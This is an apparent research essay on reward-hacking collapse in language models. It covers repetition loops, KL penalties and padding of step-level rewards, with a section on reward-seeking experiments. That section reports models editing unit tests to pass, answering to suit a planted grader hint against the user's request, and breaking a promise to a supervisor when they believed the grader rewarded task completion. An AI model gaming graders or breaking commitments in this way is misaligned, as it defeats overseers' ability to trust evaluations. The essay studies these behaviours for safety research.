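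The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value head. For each prompt, it sampled a group of eight completions, subtracted the group's average reward from each completion's reward, and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. The update then made completions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

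Before the model had seen 1% of the data, it began answering every prompt with random numbers until it reached the 256-token limit. Mukherjee gives the length of this nonsense as 256 characters, which would score −236. All eight completions had the same length, so they got the same reward. Since none was better or worse than the group average, the reward gave the model no direction in which to improve. Only the KL penalty still had any effect, and the measured drift fell to around 0.05 and stayed there.

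In Mukherjee's account, the reward levelled off but did not fall. The untrained model's summaries may have been even longer than 256 characters, in which case the numbers would have been a slight improvement. Either way, the reward stayed 236 points below the maximum.

This is a single run, but the collapse is hard to blame on reaching the maximum of the reward. The best policy would have written 20 characters, as would the best policy under almost any badly designed length reward that peaked there. Instead, the collapse made all the completions score the same, which stopped the optimisation early. Mukherjee suggests several ways to avoid this, including a larger model, a lower token limit, a stronger KL penalty and a judge that penalises incoherent text.

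The reward also doesn't explain why the model wrote numbers. The reward was the number of characters, so 256 characters of ordinary English would have scored the same. The preference for digits must have come from the samples that training happened to strengthen, or from the kinds of text the model could most easily keep producing.

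## The view that the language model's own loops are to blame

Language models fall into loops even when no reward is involved. Researchers call this text degeneration, a term that also covers dull, generic text. If reward training amplifies this tendency, it could help explain collapses that the reward doesn't favour, such as the random digits in the failed Reddit summaries.

### Loops without a reward

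In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and compared several ways of choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable. Pure sampling draws from the model's full set of probabilities. Lowering the temperature setting from its default of 1 makes sampling favour likely tokens more strongly.

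They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 12 means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Source of the text | Repetitive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
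| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |

GPT-2 assigns far higher probability to its own loops than to human writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, so they rarely write the most predictable text.

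The last row is a problem for the view because reinforcement learning normally samples from the policy, and text sampled from GPT-2 loops no more often than human text. But training can sharpen the policy's probabilities, as Choshen et al. and Kiegeland and Kreutzer found even with constant rewards. Sharpening has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, so loops should become more common as training goes on, whatever the reward measures. This inference combines separate experiments, and those on sharpening used translation models.

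### Self-reinforcement

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase's probability rises each time the phrase recurs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this self-reinforcement systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They used a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tested it on 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 made of random tokens. They repeated each sentence up to 100 times, fed the result to the model and compared each token's probability in later copies with its probability in the first.

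A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three sets. Further copies raised the average probability until it levelled off. It rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability than for random strings. In human text, by contrast, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

Greedy decoding therefore tends to get stuck in a loop. It produces a likely sentence, the kind that reinforces itself most strongly, and each copy makes the next more probable. Random sampling can break the loop by drawing a different token.

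These measurements are for whole sentences, while a model rewarded for a word may repeat a single token. Xu and colleagues found that back-to-back repetition was much more common for sentences than for words or short phrases in the greedy output they examined. Holtzman and colleagues found self-reinforcement for most of the phrases they tested, whatever their length, but the rate for a particular word would have to be measured.

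### Where the explanations conflict

Xu and colleagues leave open why models learn to copy in this way. Other researchers have proposed causes but disagree about which is fundamental.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the training objective. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token, but it puts little weight on which token ranks first and never scores text the model generates. When they trained a model this way on Wikitext-103, 44% of the four-word sequences in its greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. One continuation about a song's lyrics listed a few languages and then repeated "Portuguese" over and over.

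They then added a term to the training loss. For each word $c$ that had already appeared in the context and was not the correct next word, the term is

$$-\log(1 - p(c))$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that the model gives to $c$. The loss grows with that probability, so training pushes it down. After further training against repeated sequences in the model's own output, repeats fell to 5.8%. Perplexity on human text rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

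Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame language itself. They start with a simplified model, a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Let $B$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each of $n$ words to each other word, and let $\zeta$ be the share of its entries above zero, so that a word has $\zeta n$ possible successors on average. Their measure of repetition is

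$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})$, adds up every word's chance of being followed by itself $2k$ steps later, which is an upper bound on the chance of going round the same $k$-step loop twice. The denominator lowers the score when there are many routes to choose from. Under greedy decoding each word has only one successor, so $\zeta n$ is 1 and the sum can be infinite.

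Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition comes mainly from words with high inflow, meaning that many other words lead to them with high probability. The text keeps returning to such a word and can then repeat the words that followed it before.

This model leaves out self-reinforcement. If "oranges" follows "love" 2% of the time in a Markov model, it still follows 2% of the time after a hundred copies of "I love oranges". Xu and colleagues object to the simplification for this reason. Fu and colleagues extend their result to more general models, but they assume that departures from the Markov probabilities average out to zero, while self-reinforcement consistently raises them.

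Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that a simpler cause underlies all of these accounts, which is that models learn repetition from their training text. They sorted each of five datasets by how repetitive the texts were, split it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

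In a second experiment, they trained a model on all of Wikitext-103 but often hid repeated word pairs from its attention, the mechanism that lets it use earlier words. This cut the share of repeated word pairs in greedy output from 47% to 10%, while hiding the same number of random words cut it only to 38%. Hiding repeated pairs also made the model's predictions worse, raising its perplexity on human text from 22 to 28.

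The data may be to blame for loops even though people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, because they do reuse words, especially those tied to their topic. Li and colleagues found that hiding the earlier uses of such words made a model noticeably worse at predicting the later ones. Copying from the context therefore helps a model predict ordinary text, and a loop may result from too much of the same copying.

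Li and colleagues also tested the inflow account. Fu and colleagues had reduced repetition by merging high-inflow word pairs into single words. Li and colleagues found that merging only the pairs that recurred within a text worked nearly as well, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse.

Their case against blaming the training objective is weaker. They removed most of the repetition by changing what the model could learn from the data while keeping the usual objective, but Welleck and colleagues also removed most of it by changing only the objective. Either change can be enough, but neither experiment shows that the other factor doesn't matter.

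Li and colleagues also disagree with Xu and colleagues, arguing that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text rather than the cause of the loops. Xu and colleagues trained a model on artificially repeated sentences to make each copy less likely than the one before. Repeated sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9% of its greedy output, and repeated four-word sequences from 44% to 22%. When Li and colleagues tried the same method on GPT-2, repeated four-word sequences fell only from 33% to 28%.

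Xu and colleagues' own comparison suggests that training can make loops less likely to start without removing the self-reinforcement that sustains them. Models trained with the method of Welleck and colleagues looped far less, but a sentence still became more probable with each copy that the researchers fed in.

A comparison of 17 models suggests that training data doesn't fully explain the repetition either. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens, repeatedly added the most likely next token given only the last two, and counted how often this ended in one token repeating forever. It did so in 43% of runs for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, two models of similar size trained on the same data.

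The larger GPT-Neo models reached the newline token from more than half of the starting pairs but almost never stayed on it, while the Pythia models did stay. So models can reach the same token without being equally prone to repeat it. The test is weak evidence about longer texts, because with 16 tokens of context instead of two, four of the six models that Vera Zúñiga tested no longer got stuck.

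### Inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the parts of the network that produce the copying. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. This could explain self-reinforcement directly. In a run of "rain rain rain", every "rain" before the last was followed by another "rain", so each copy adds to the evidence for one more.

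Other work points to individual neurons. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which switching off a small set of neurons greatly reduced repetitive text. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such neurons are often downstream of induction heads and amplify the copying signal. Removing these neurons and induction heads altogether could impair the model, because induction heads also help it learn a task from examples in its prompt.

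Loops probably have more than one mechanism. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared loops that followed natural text with loops they induced with patterns in the prompt. Attention heads played different roles in the first few repetitions than in later cycles. According to the survey, one of the two mechanisms they found appears early in training and has no dedicated circuit; attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as newlines.

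*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a paper on small models that transcribe scanned documents, also concludes that text degeneration has no single root cause. If reward training strengthens the same mechanisms that make language models loop, switching off the repetition neurons in a collapsed policy should stop its loops.

### Loops in larger and newer models

Larger models repeat themselves less, but size alone doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that in one family of models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and more slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself often. Training on instructions and answers that were not repetitive helped, cutting the share of repeated word pairs in Llama 2 7B's output from 48% to 15%. Training on instructions built from Wikitext-103 raised it to 54%.

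Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, also loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. The models looped most at low temperatures, and most of them looped more on harder problems. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning looped far more than the stronger model did, so imitation training can make looping worse even without a reward.

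*SEER* (2025) summarises an explanation for the loops. When the correct next step is hard to predict, training can leave the model giving too much probability to an easier continuation, such as repeating an earlier step. Sampling more randomly reduces the loops but doesn't correct the probabilities.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes loops of numbers from loops of statements. Reasoning models produced number loops about as often as other language models did, but produced statement loops much more often. The paper traces them to attention that concentrates on recent tokens and a few fixed positions, so that a repetitive passage reinforces itself. Reasoning models differ from other language models in several ways, including longer outputs, so this comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the extra loops.

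### What a loop costs under a KL penalty

None of this explains how a tendency to loop would interact with a reward. The following reconstruction is not from any of the sources, and its numbers are invented. It assumes that the reward is one point per copy of a word, β is 1, and the text has room for 50 copies. The reference model gives the first copy a probability of 0.0001, the second 0.1, the third 0.5, the fourth 0.9, and every later copy 0.99.

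As in the full-stop example, always writing the word costs $\ln(1/p)$ at each position, where $p$ is now the reference probability of that copy:

| Copy | Reference probability | KL cost | Total reward minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0001 | 9.21 | −8.2 |
| 2nd | 0.1 | 2.30 | −9.5 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 0.69 | −9.2 |
| 4th | 0.9 | 0.11 | −8.3 |
| 5th to 50th | 0.99 | 0.01 each | 37.2 after the 50th |

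Together, the 50 copies add about 12.8 nats of KL (nats are the unit when the logarithms are natural), and the first copy accounts for almost three-quarters of that. If every copy kept a probability of 0.0001, the total would be about 460 nats, far more than the 50 points of reward available. At this β, the reward for the loop exceeds its KL penalty only because of self-reinforcement.

The total stays negative until the 13th copy, so writing five copies is worse than writing none, but writing 50 is better than either. According to the formula in the previous section, the best policy almost always writes a long run of the word. Without self-reinforcement, it would use the word at only about 0.03% of positions.

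Self-reinforcement also raises the value of β below which the full loop beats writing no copies, from about 0.11 to about 3.9. A penalty that looks strong enough given the word's ordinary frequency may therefore be much too weak to prevent a loop.

Self-reinforcement could also help training to discover the loop. In this example, once the reference model has written the word, the chance that it goes on to write 49 more copies in a row is

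$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.99^{46} \approx 0.028$$

or about 1 in 35. If every copy kept a probability of 0.0001, such a run would never turn up in practice. When one does turn up, it earns 50 times as much as a text with a single copy.

If the reward is for using the word at all, the 49 extra copies add no reward, but they raise the KL divergence by only about 3.6 nats in total. With β at 0.1, that is a penalty of 0.36 points, which does little to stop a loop that training has started for some other reason. The runs that produced "Vampire Vampire Vampire" had no KL penalty, so a small KL penalty cannot explain them, though self-reinforcement could still have made extra copies common in the samples.

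The example depends on the assumed probabilities, which anyone with GPT-2 can easily check by feeding it successive copies of a word and reading off the probability of the next copy. If that probability rose only to 0.5 and stayed there, the penalty for 50 copies would be about 45 nats, and the reward from the loop would barely exceed it.

### Predictable text with little variety

In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (October 2026), Shin, Yun and colleagues trained a text generator to write about politics or science, and measured how predictable and how varied the text was as it collapsed. The learned reward was the probability that a separate language model assigned to the text being about the topic.

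They measured perplexity with GPT-2 Large, and variety with word entropy, which is high when a text spreads its tokens over a large vocabulary and zero when it repeats a single token. Two methods that trained the generator directly, FAV-B and Flow-GRPO, gave these results, averaged over five runs:

| Topic and method | Reward | Perplexity | Word entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, before training | 0.31 | 42.2 | 5.11 |
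| Politics, FAV-B | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Politics, Flow-GRPO | 0.46 | 2.3 | 0.55 |
| Science, before training | 0.13 | 42.2 | 5.11 |
| Science, FAV-B | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Science, Flow-GRPO | 0.59 | 2.5 | 0.33 |

Perplexity and entropy both fell, and the samples had collapsed into a few tokens. Some science samples consisted only of full stops, some politics samples repeated "a", and another politics sample repeated "impression". Judged by perplexity alone, this collapse could look like an improvement in fluency.

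The low perplexity fits the view that loops incur little KL penalty, since these texts were about as predictable to GPT-2 Large as its own greedy output. But GPT-2 Large didn't generate the texts, so its perplexity figures don't show how large the KL penalty against the original generator would be.

Self-reinforcement is also a hard way to explain the generator's repetition, because the generator produces all 1,024 tokens together in four steps, not one at a time with each conditioned on the last. Tokens may still influence one another between steps, but a simpler explanation is that a change to shared weights could make the same token more likely at every position. If so, token-by-token self-reinforcement can contribute to a page of one repeated word but isn't necessary for it.

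Shin and colleagues' own method reached much higher rewards than the loops did. It leaves the generator unchanged and trains a second model to choose the generator's random input. Its rewards were 0.93 for politics and 0.94 for science, with perplexity and entropy close to their original values, so the loops were not simply the texts that maximize the reward.

### Which word the model repeats

Self-reinforcement helps explain why a collapse takes the form of a loop, but almost any phrase can reinforce itself, so something else must determine which phrase the model repeats. When the reward depends on how often a particular word appears, the reward largely determines the phrase. In the runs by Shin and colleagues, "a" and "impression" had no obvious connection to politics, and full stops had none to science.

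The research on looping partly predicts which token a model will repeat. Xu and colleagues found that more likely sentences reinforce themselves more strongly, and the models that Vera Zúñiga tested tended to end on common tokens. Only one of the 13 endpoints that Vera Zúñiga could check had a higher inflow than most tokens of similar frequency. So if the reward leaves the choice open, we might expect the model to repeat a common token, such as a full stop or a newline. "Impression" doesn't fit that pattern, and chance in the early samples may decide such cases.

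The full-stop exercise can't separate these influences, because a full stop is both the rewarded token and a very common one. A better test would give the same reward for every use of any word from a list of 20, some common and some rare. If the model's own loops guide the collapse, training should usually lead to repetition of the words that the starting model was already most likely to repeat.

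Another test would use the same KL penalty and the same reward for each copy, but start one run from ordinary GPT-2 and another from a version trained so that words don't become more likely when repeated. If the starting model's loops are to blame, the first run should collapse at values of β that leave the second readable. If both collapsed at the same β, the loops would have had little to do with it.

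## The view that serious reward hacking is a different thing

GPT-2 fills a page with full stops because training made full stops more likely. This explanation doesn't require GPT-2 to represent the program that counts them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case that needs another explanation. A user asks a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains what looks like stray metadata about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

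On the fourth view, serious reward hacking resembles the second case, and the first tells us little about it.

### Habits and beliefs about the grader

The full paper on the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor that watches the model in use. The definition covers models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that pursue it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining. Reward-seeking is a matter of degree, and a model may reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

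Reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always adds `pytest.mark.skip`, which skips the test, when a coding test is difficult. That is a hack, but it can be a narrow habit that involves no reasoning about reward. GPT-2's full stops are a habit of this kind. A reward-seeker can also behave well, since doing the task properly often earns a high score.

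The difference matters most when the grader changes. If the reward switches from full stops to commas, GPT-2 will keep writing full stops until more training changes its weights, but a reward-seeker that has read about the switch could use commas in its next answer. A false rumour of a switch could have the same effect. To predict what GPT-2 will write, we need to know the reward it trained on, the KL penalty and its token probabilities. For the reward-seeker, we also need to know what it believes about its grader, and the research on loops doesn't help with that.

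Reward-seeking is also harder to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the designers intended, a reward-seeker gives the same answers as a model whose goal is to follow the designers' intentions, so training has nothing to penalise. Højmark and colleagues expect the two to diverge where the grader is absent, flawed or powerless.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Reading a model's written reasoning is an unreliable way to find reward-seeking, because a model can act on a belief without stating it. If the prompt states the grader's preference, a capable model may not believe it, or may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that.

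Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents:

1. They chose a feature of computer code with no right answer, such as whether a Python program builds a list with a for-loop or with a more compact expression called a list comprehension.
2. They described two fictional worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
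3. A language model turned each description into about 9,000 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents covered only what the grader and the users preferred. If they had shown AI models following those preferences, the model could simply have imitated them.
4. They trained one copy of the model on each set of documents.
5. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured how often each used comprehensions.

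The result is the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. The first rate comes from the copy that believes the grader prefers $f$ and the other party prefers the opposite, and the second from the copy with the reverse beliefs. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that followed the other party's.

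The experiment includes the second party because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. This kind of inference spoiled an earlier version of the experiment. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. The method therefore seems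 better for comparing related models than for establishing whom a single model obeys.

### Measurements before and after reinforcement learning

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from an o3 run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They used three coding features and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gap changed much less on pairings without the grader, which should also have shifted if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

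Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could finish only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
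|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader valued honesty.

Training that rewards hacking also had a large effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks. The reward depended on unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, and both models learned to edit the tests. On the comprehension feature, the average grader gap rose after this training from 33 points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders as well as a specific trick.

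This is good evidence that a habit and a belief about the grader are different things, but it doesn't show that the difference depends on whether the reward is countable or learned. Redwood's models were rewarded by programs, with no learned judge. Their training differed from the full-stop exercise in that the models were far more capable than GPT-2, gpt-oss-120b already had a sizeable grader gap, and each coding task had its own tests to pass.

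The increase during ordinary training may not be general. It comes from one run of one model, and vigji (2026) failed to reproduce it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, which compared published checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning. The failure is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the setup didn't suit it.

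### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, uses a toy model to study when training should produce reward-seeking. On each attempt at a task, the model being trained either reasons about reward or uses a local skill, a way to score well on that task without reasoning about reward. Training strengthens whichever approach earns more reward, and each approach improves with use. Each task has its own scoring, but progress on one can carry over to others.

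In a single environment, reward-seeking can outcompete the local skill if it starts with an advantage and the skill improves slowly. It can also do so from an equal start if it improves much faster. Adding environments can shift the outcome toward reward-seeking, because it may be useful in all of them while each local skill helps in only one.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that reasoning about the grader always earns one point and carries over completely between $N$ environments. Each environment has a local skill that earns $s$ points on average, starts at $s_0 = 0.5$ and doesn't carry over. If $p$ is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about the grader, then

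$$\frac{dp}{dt} = N\,p(1-p)(1-s), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = (1-p)\,s(1-s)$$

The first equation adds up reward-seeking's advantage, $1-s$, over all the environments. In the second, the local skill improves only through the attempts that use it. Dividing one by the other gives $dp/ds = Np/s$, so the share at the end of training is

$$p_{\text{end}} = \frac{p_0}{s_0^{\,N}}$$

or almost 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If the model starts by reasoning about the grader in one attempt in 10,000, the results are:

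| Environments | Share of attempts that reason about the grader after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 14 | almost 100% |

With one environment, the share at most doubles before the local skill catches up, but with 14 it grows so fast that the local skills never catch up. If local skills carried over completely too, they would also improve $N$ times as fast, and the share would only double regardless of the number of environments.

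*Physics of RL* finds the same trend in simulations with varied environments, provided that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as the direct skills. The post describes some of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including that practising a local skill never makes the model better at reward-seeking. One reader pointed out in a reply that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training could therefore favour ordinary general skills instead.

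Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, supports the prediction about variety more formally. It introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, and predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that could do equally well in training. Even if variety favours that family, it may not favour reward-seeking in particular.

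Training on a single countable reward is the least varied case. Reasoning about the grader gives no obvious advantage when the task is to write full stops, and if the reasoning counts towards a fixed length, it leaves less room for them. GPT-2 presumably never reasons about its grader, in which case $p_0$ would be zero and adding environments would not raise it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the last point more generally with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a trait. In a simple form, if a share $q$ of outputs have a trait, selection changes that share in proportion to

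$$q(1-q)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}})$$

where the two averages are the rewards of outputs with and without the trait. In the paper's toy experiment, an unrewarded trait became more common when it went along with the quality that did earn reward, much as "hilarious" spread in the model that Khalifa and colleagues trained to write "amusing". But when $q$ is zero, so is the change, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same limit to motives that a model never explores.

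### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges the idea that reinforcement learning by default produces agents that want reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, which makes similar behavior more likely but need not make the model want reward.

Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if it explores widely enough. Turner compares this to how a drug might produce more reward in someone's brain than anything else could, yet a person who never takes it won't become addicted. Højmark and colleagues accept the basic point and cite Turner for the claim that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward.

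The argument clearly fits the full-stop exercise, where reward strengthened a way of writing. It can also explain test editing as a series of steps that training reinforced because they led to high scores. Reasoning about the grader can be one of those steps, and if it often comes before a high score, training will make it more common too. As Puria writes in *Puria's Shortform* (2026), highly rewarded behaviours become more skilled and also reinforce the motivation behind them.

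Reward-seeking would then be a habit of thought, strengthened by the same process that strengthened full stops. Turner's argument is compatible with models that seek reward, but not with the claim that training inevitably produces them. It is persuasive about how such models arise, but the fourth view is more persuasive about what happens afterwards, because a model with this habit can change its behaviour whenever its beliefs change, without further training.

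The comparison with drugs fits today's language models less well. A person can avoid a drug because they foresee what it would do to them, but a model has no similar reason to avoid thinking about graders, and its training text is full of tests, marks and rewards. On tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. If $p_0$ were 30% in the simplified model above, training in a single environment would raise the share to 60%.

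### Predictions for a model trained only on a countable reward

The accounts lead to the same prediction for GPT-2. Rewarding full stops should produce a habit, and reward-seeking cannot develop because the model never reasons about a grader.

They could make different predictions about a capable reasoning model trained on the same count. If reward shapes only writing habits here, the model should learn to use many full stops, and its grader gap should hardly change. Documents saying that the grader now rewards commas should have little effect on it. The toy model allows for a moderate rise in the gap if the reasoning model often reasons about graders from the start, but not if the full-stop habit forms quickly. A large rise would suggest that much less varied training can produce reward-seeking than the toy model implies.

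A stronger test would use hundreds of rewards, each based on counting a different feature of the text. One task might reward full stops, another commas and another an exact length, with a clue in each prompt about which rule applied. No single punctuation habit would work on every task, but a model that always inferred what the grader was counting would do well. The toy model predicts that this reasoning would take over as the number of rules grew. On Turner's argument, it would do so only if the model tried it early enough for training to reinforce it.

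The model might also just learn to follow the clues as instructions, so researchers would need to measure its grader gap before and after training. If the gap rose sharply, the break that the fourth view describes would be between narrow and varied training. It could then occur with rewards as simple as counting full stops, while a learned reward applied to one narrow task might produce only a habit.

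## Does repetition come back when a learned reward is added up over steps or length?

Some learned rewards are sums, just as a full-stop count is. The closest match to the full-stop exercise is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, when training adds up the scores. A language model can then get a higher reward by writing more steps.

### Scoring a solution step by step

A program can check a model's final answer to a mathematics problem. This correctness reward is hard to game, but it comes only at the end and gives no credit for partial progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found that models learned nothing from such a reward if they almost never produced the right output to begin with. Partial credit could solve this problem, although Clay and colleagues note that process reward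 models, which score intermediate steps, have had mixed results.

A process reward model takes the question and the solution so far, then scores how likely the latest step is to be correct. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. Both are usually language models with a new output layer.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled solution steps automatically to train a process reward model. Another model tried eight times to complete the solution from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing therefore counts as correct as long as the model can still finish the solution from there.

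They then used the scores as rewards. In their main experiments, a solution with $K$ steps earned

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K + 5C$$

where $r_k$ is the score of step $k$, and $C$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Each $r_k$ is a judgement of quality, but the sum also depends on the number of steps.

Other ways of combining the scores create other incentives. Suppose that three steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The model could add ten trivial but correct steps that score 0.9 each, or it could keep only the first step:

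| Method | Original three steps | With ten trivial steps added | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 11.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Padding a solution with trivial steps greatly increases the sum of its step scores. It raises the average slightly, because the trivial steps dilute the weak one, but a single good step scores higher still. Padding doesn't raise the minimum, which is also highest for a single step. If the reward causes repetition, the way step scores are combined should predict how models exploit them.

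### "Step ready"

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, with PPO and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the model's solutions filled up with short steps, and eventually with single words and emoji. One solution began with five steps, such as "Establish formula" and "Solve", that outlined a plan without carrying it out. These scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps included "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The total was 146.42, and a step can score at most 1, so the solution had at least 147 steps.

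The model's accuracy on MATH fell from 24.90% before training to 11.16% after the first of five passes through the training data, and it fell further in later passes. A model trained on the correctness reward alone reached 30.58% after all five passes.

The process reward model correctly scored the filler far below the opening steps. But the scores are summed, so any positive score raises the total. At 0.12 points each, 42 copies of "Step ready" add up to slightly more than the reward for a correct answer. This strongly supports the view that the reward causes the repetition, and two comparisons provide further support.

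In one comparison, an outcome reward model replaced the process reward model. Accuracy was 30.57%, and solution length and the number of steps changed much as they did with the correctness reward alone. A learned reward was therefore not enough to cause the padding, although this one may have added little to the correctness check.

In the other comparison, which involved no training, Gao and colleagues took a correct solution and either added nonsense steps or repeated a step from the middle. Both changes raised the summed score far above the original's. The optimiser and the language model's own loops can't have caused the higher scores, because the researchers added the repetition themselves.

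Training also included a KL penalty, with β at 0.1, which did not prevent the collapse. At that β, adding a step that earns 0.12 points increases the total reward if the step adds less than 1.2 nats of KL, which means that the reference model would write it more than 30% of the time. "Step ready" is surely much less likely than that in an ordinary solution, but after a long run of similar steps, self-reinforcement could raise its probability above 30%. Gao and colleagues didn't measure this, but it would explain why the penalty didn't prevent the filler.

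### Keeping the total bounded

Gao and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. The one they call Clip replaces each score with

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

where η is a chosen threshold. With η at 0.5, for example, the five planning steps would earn zero and "Step ready" would lose 0.38 points. Adding a step can never raise the total.

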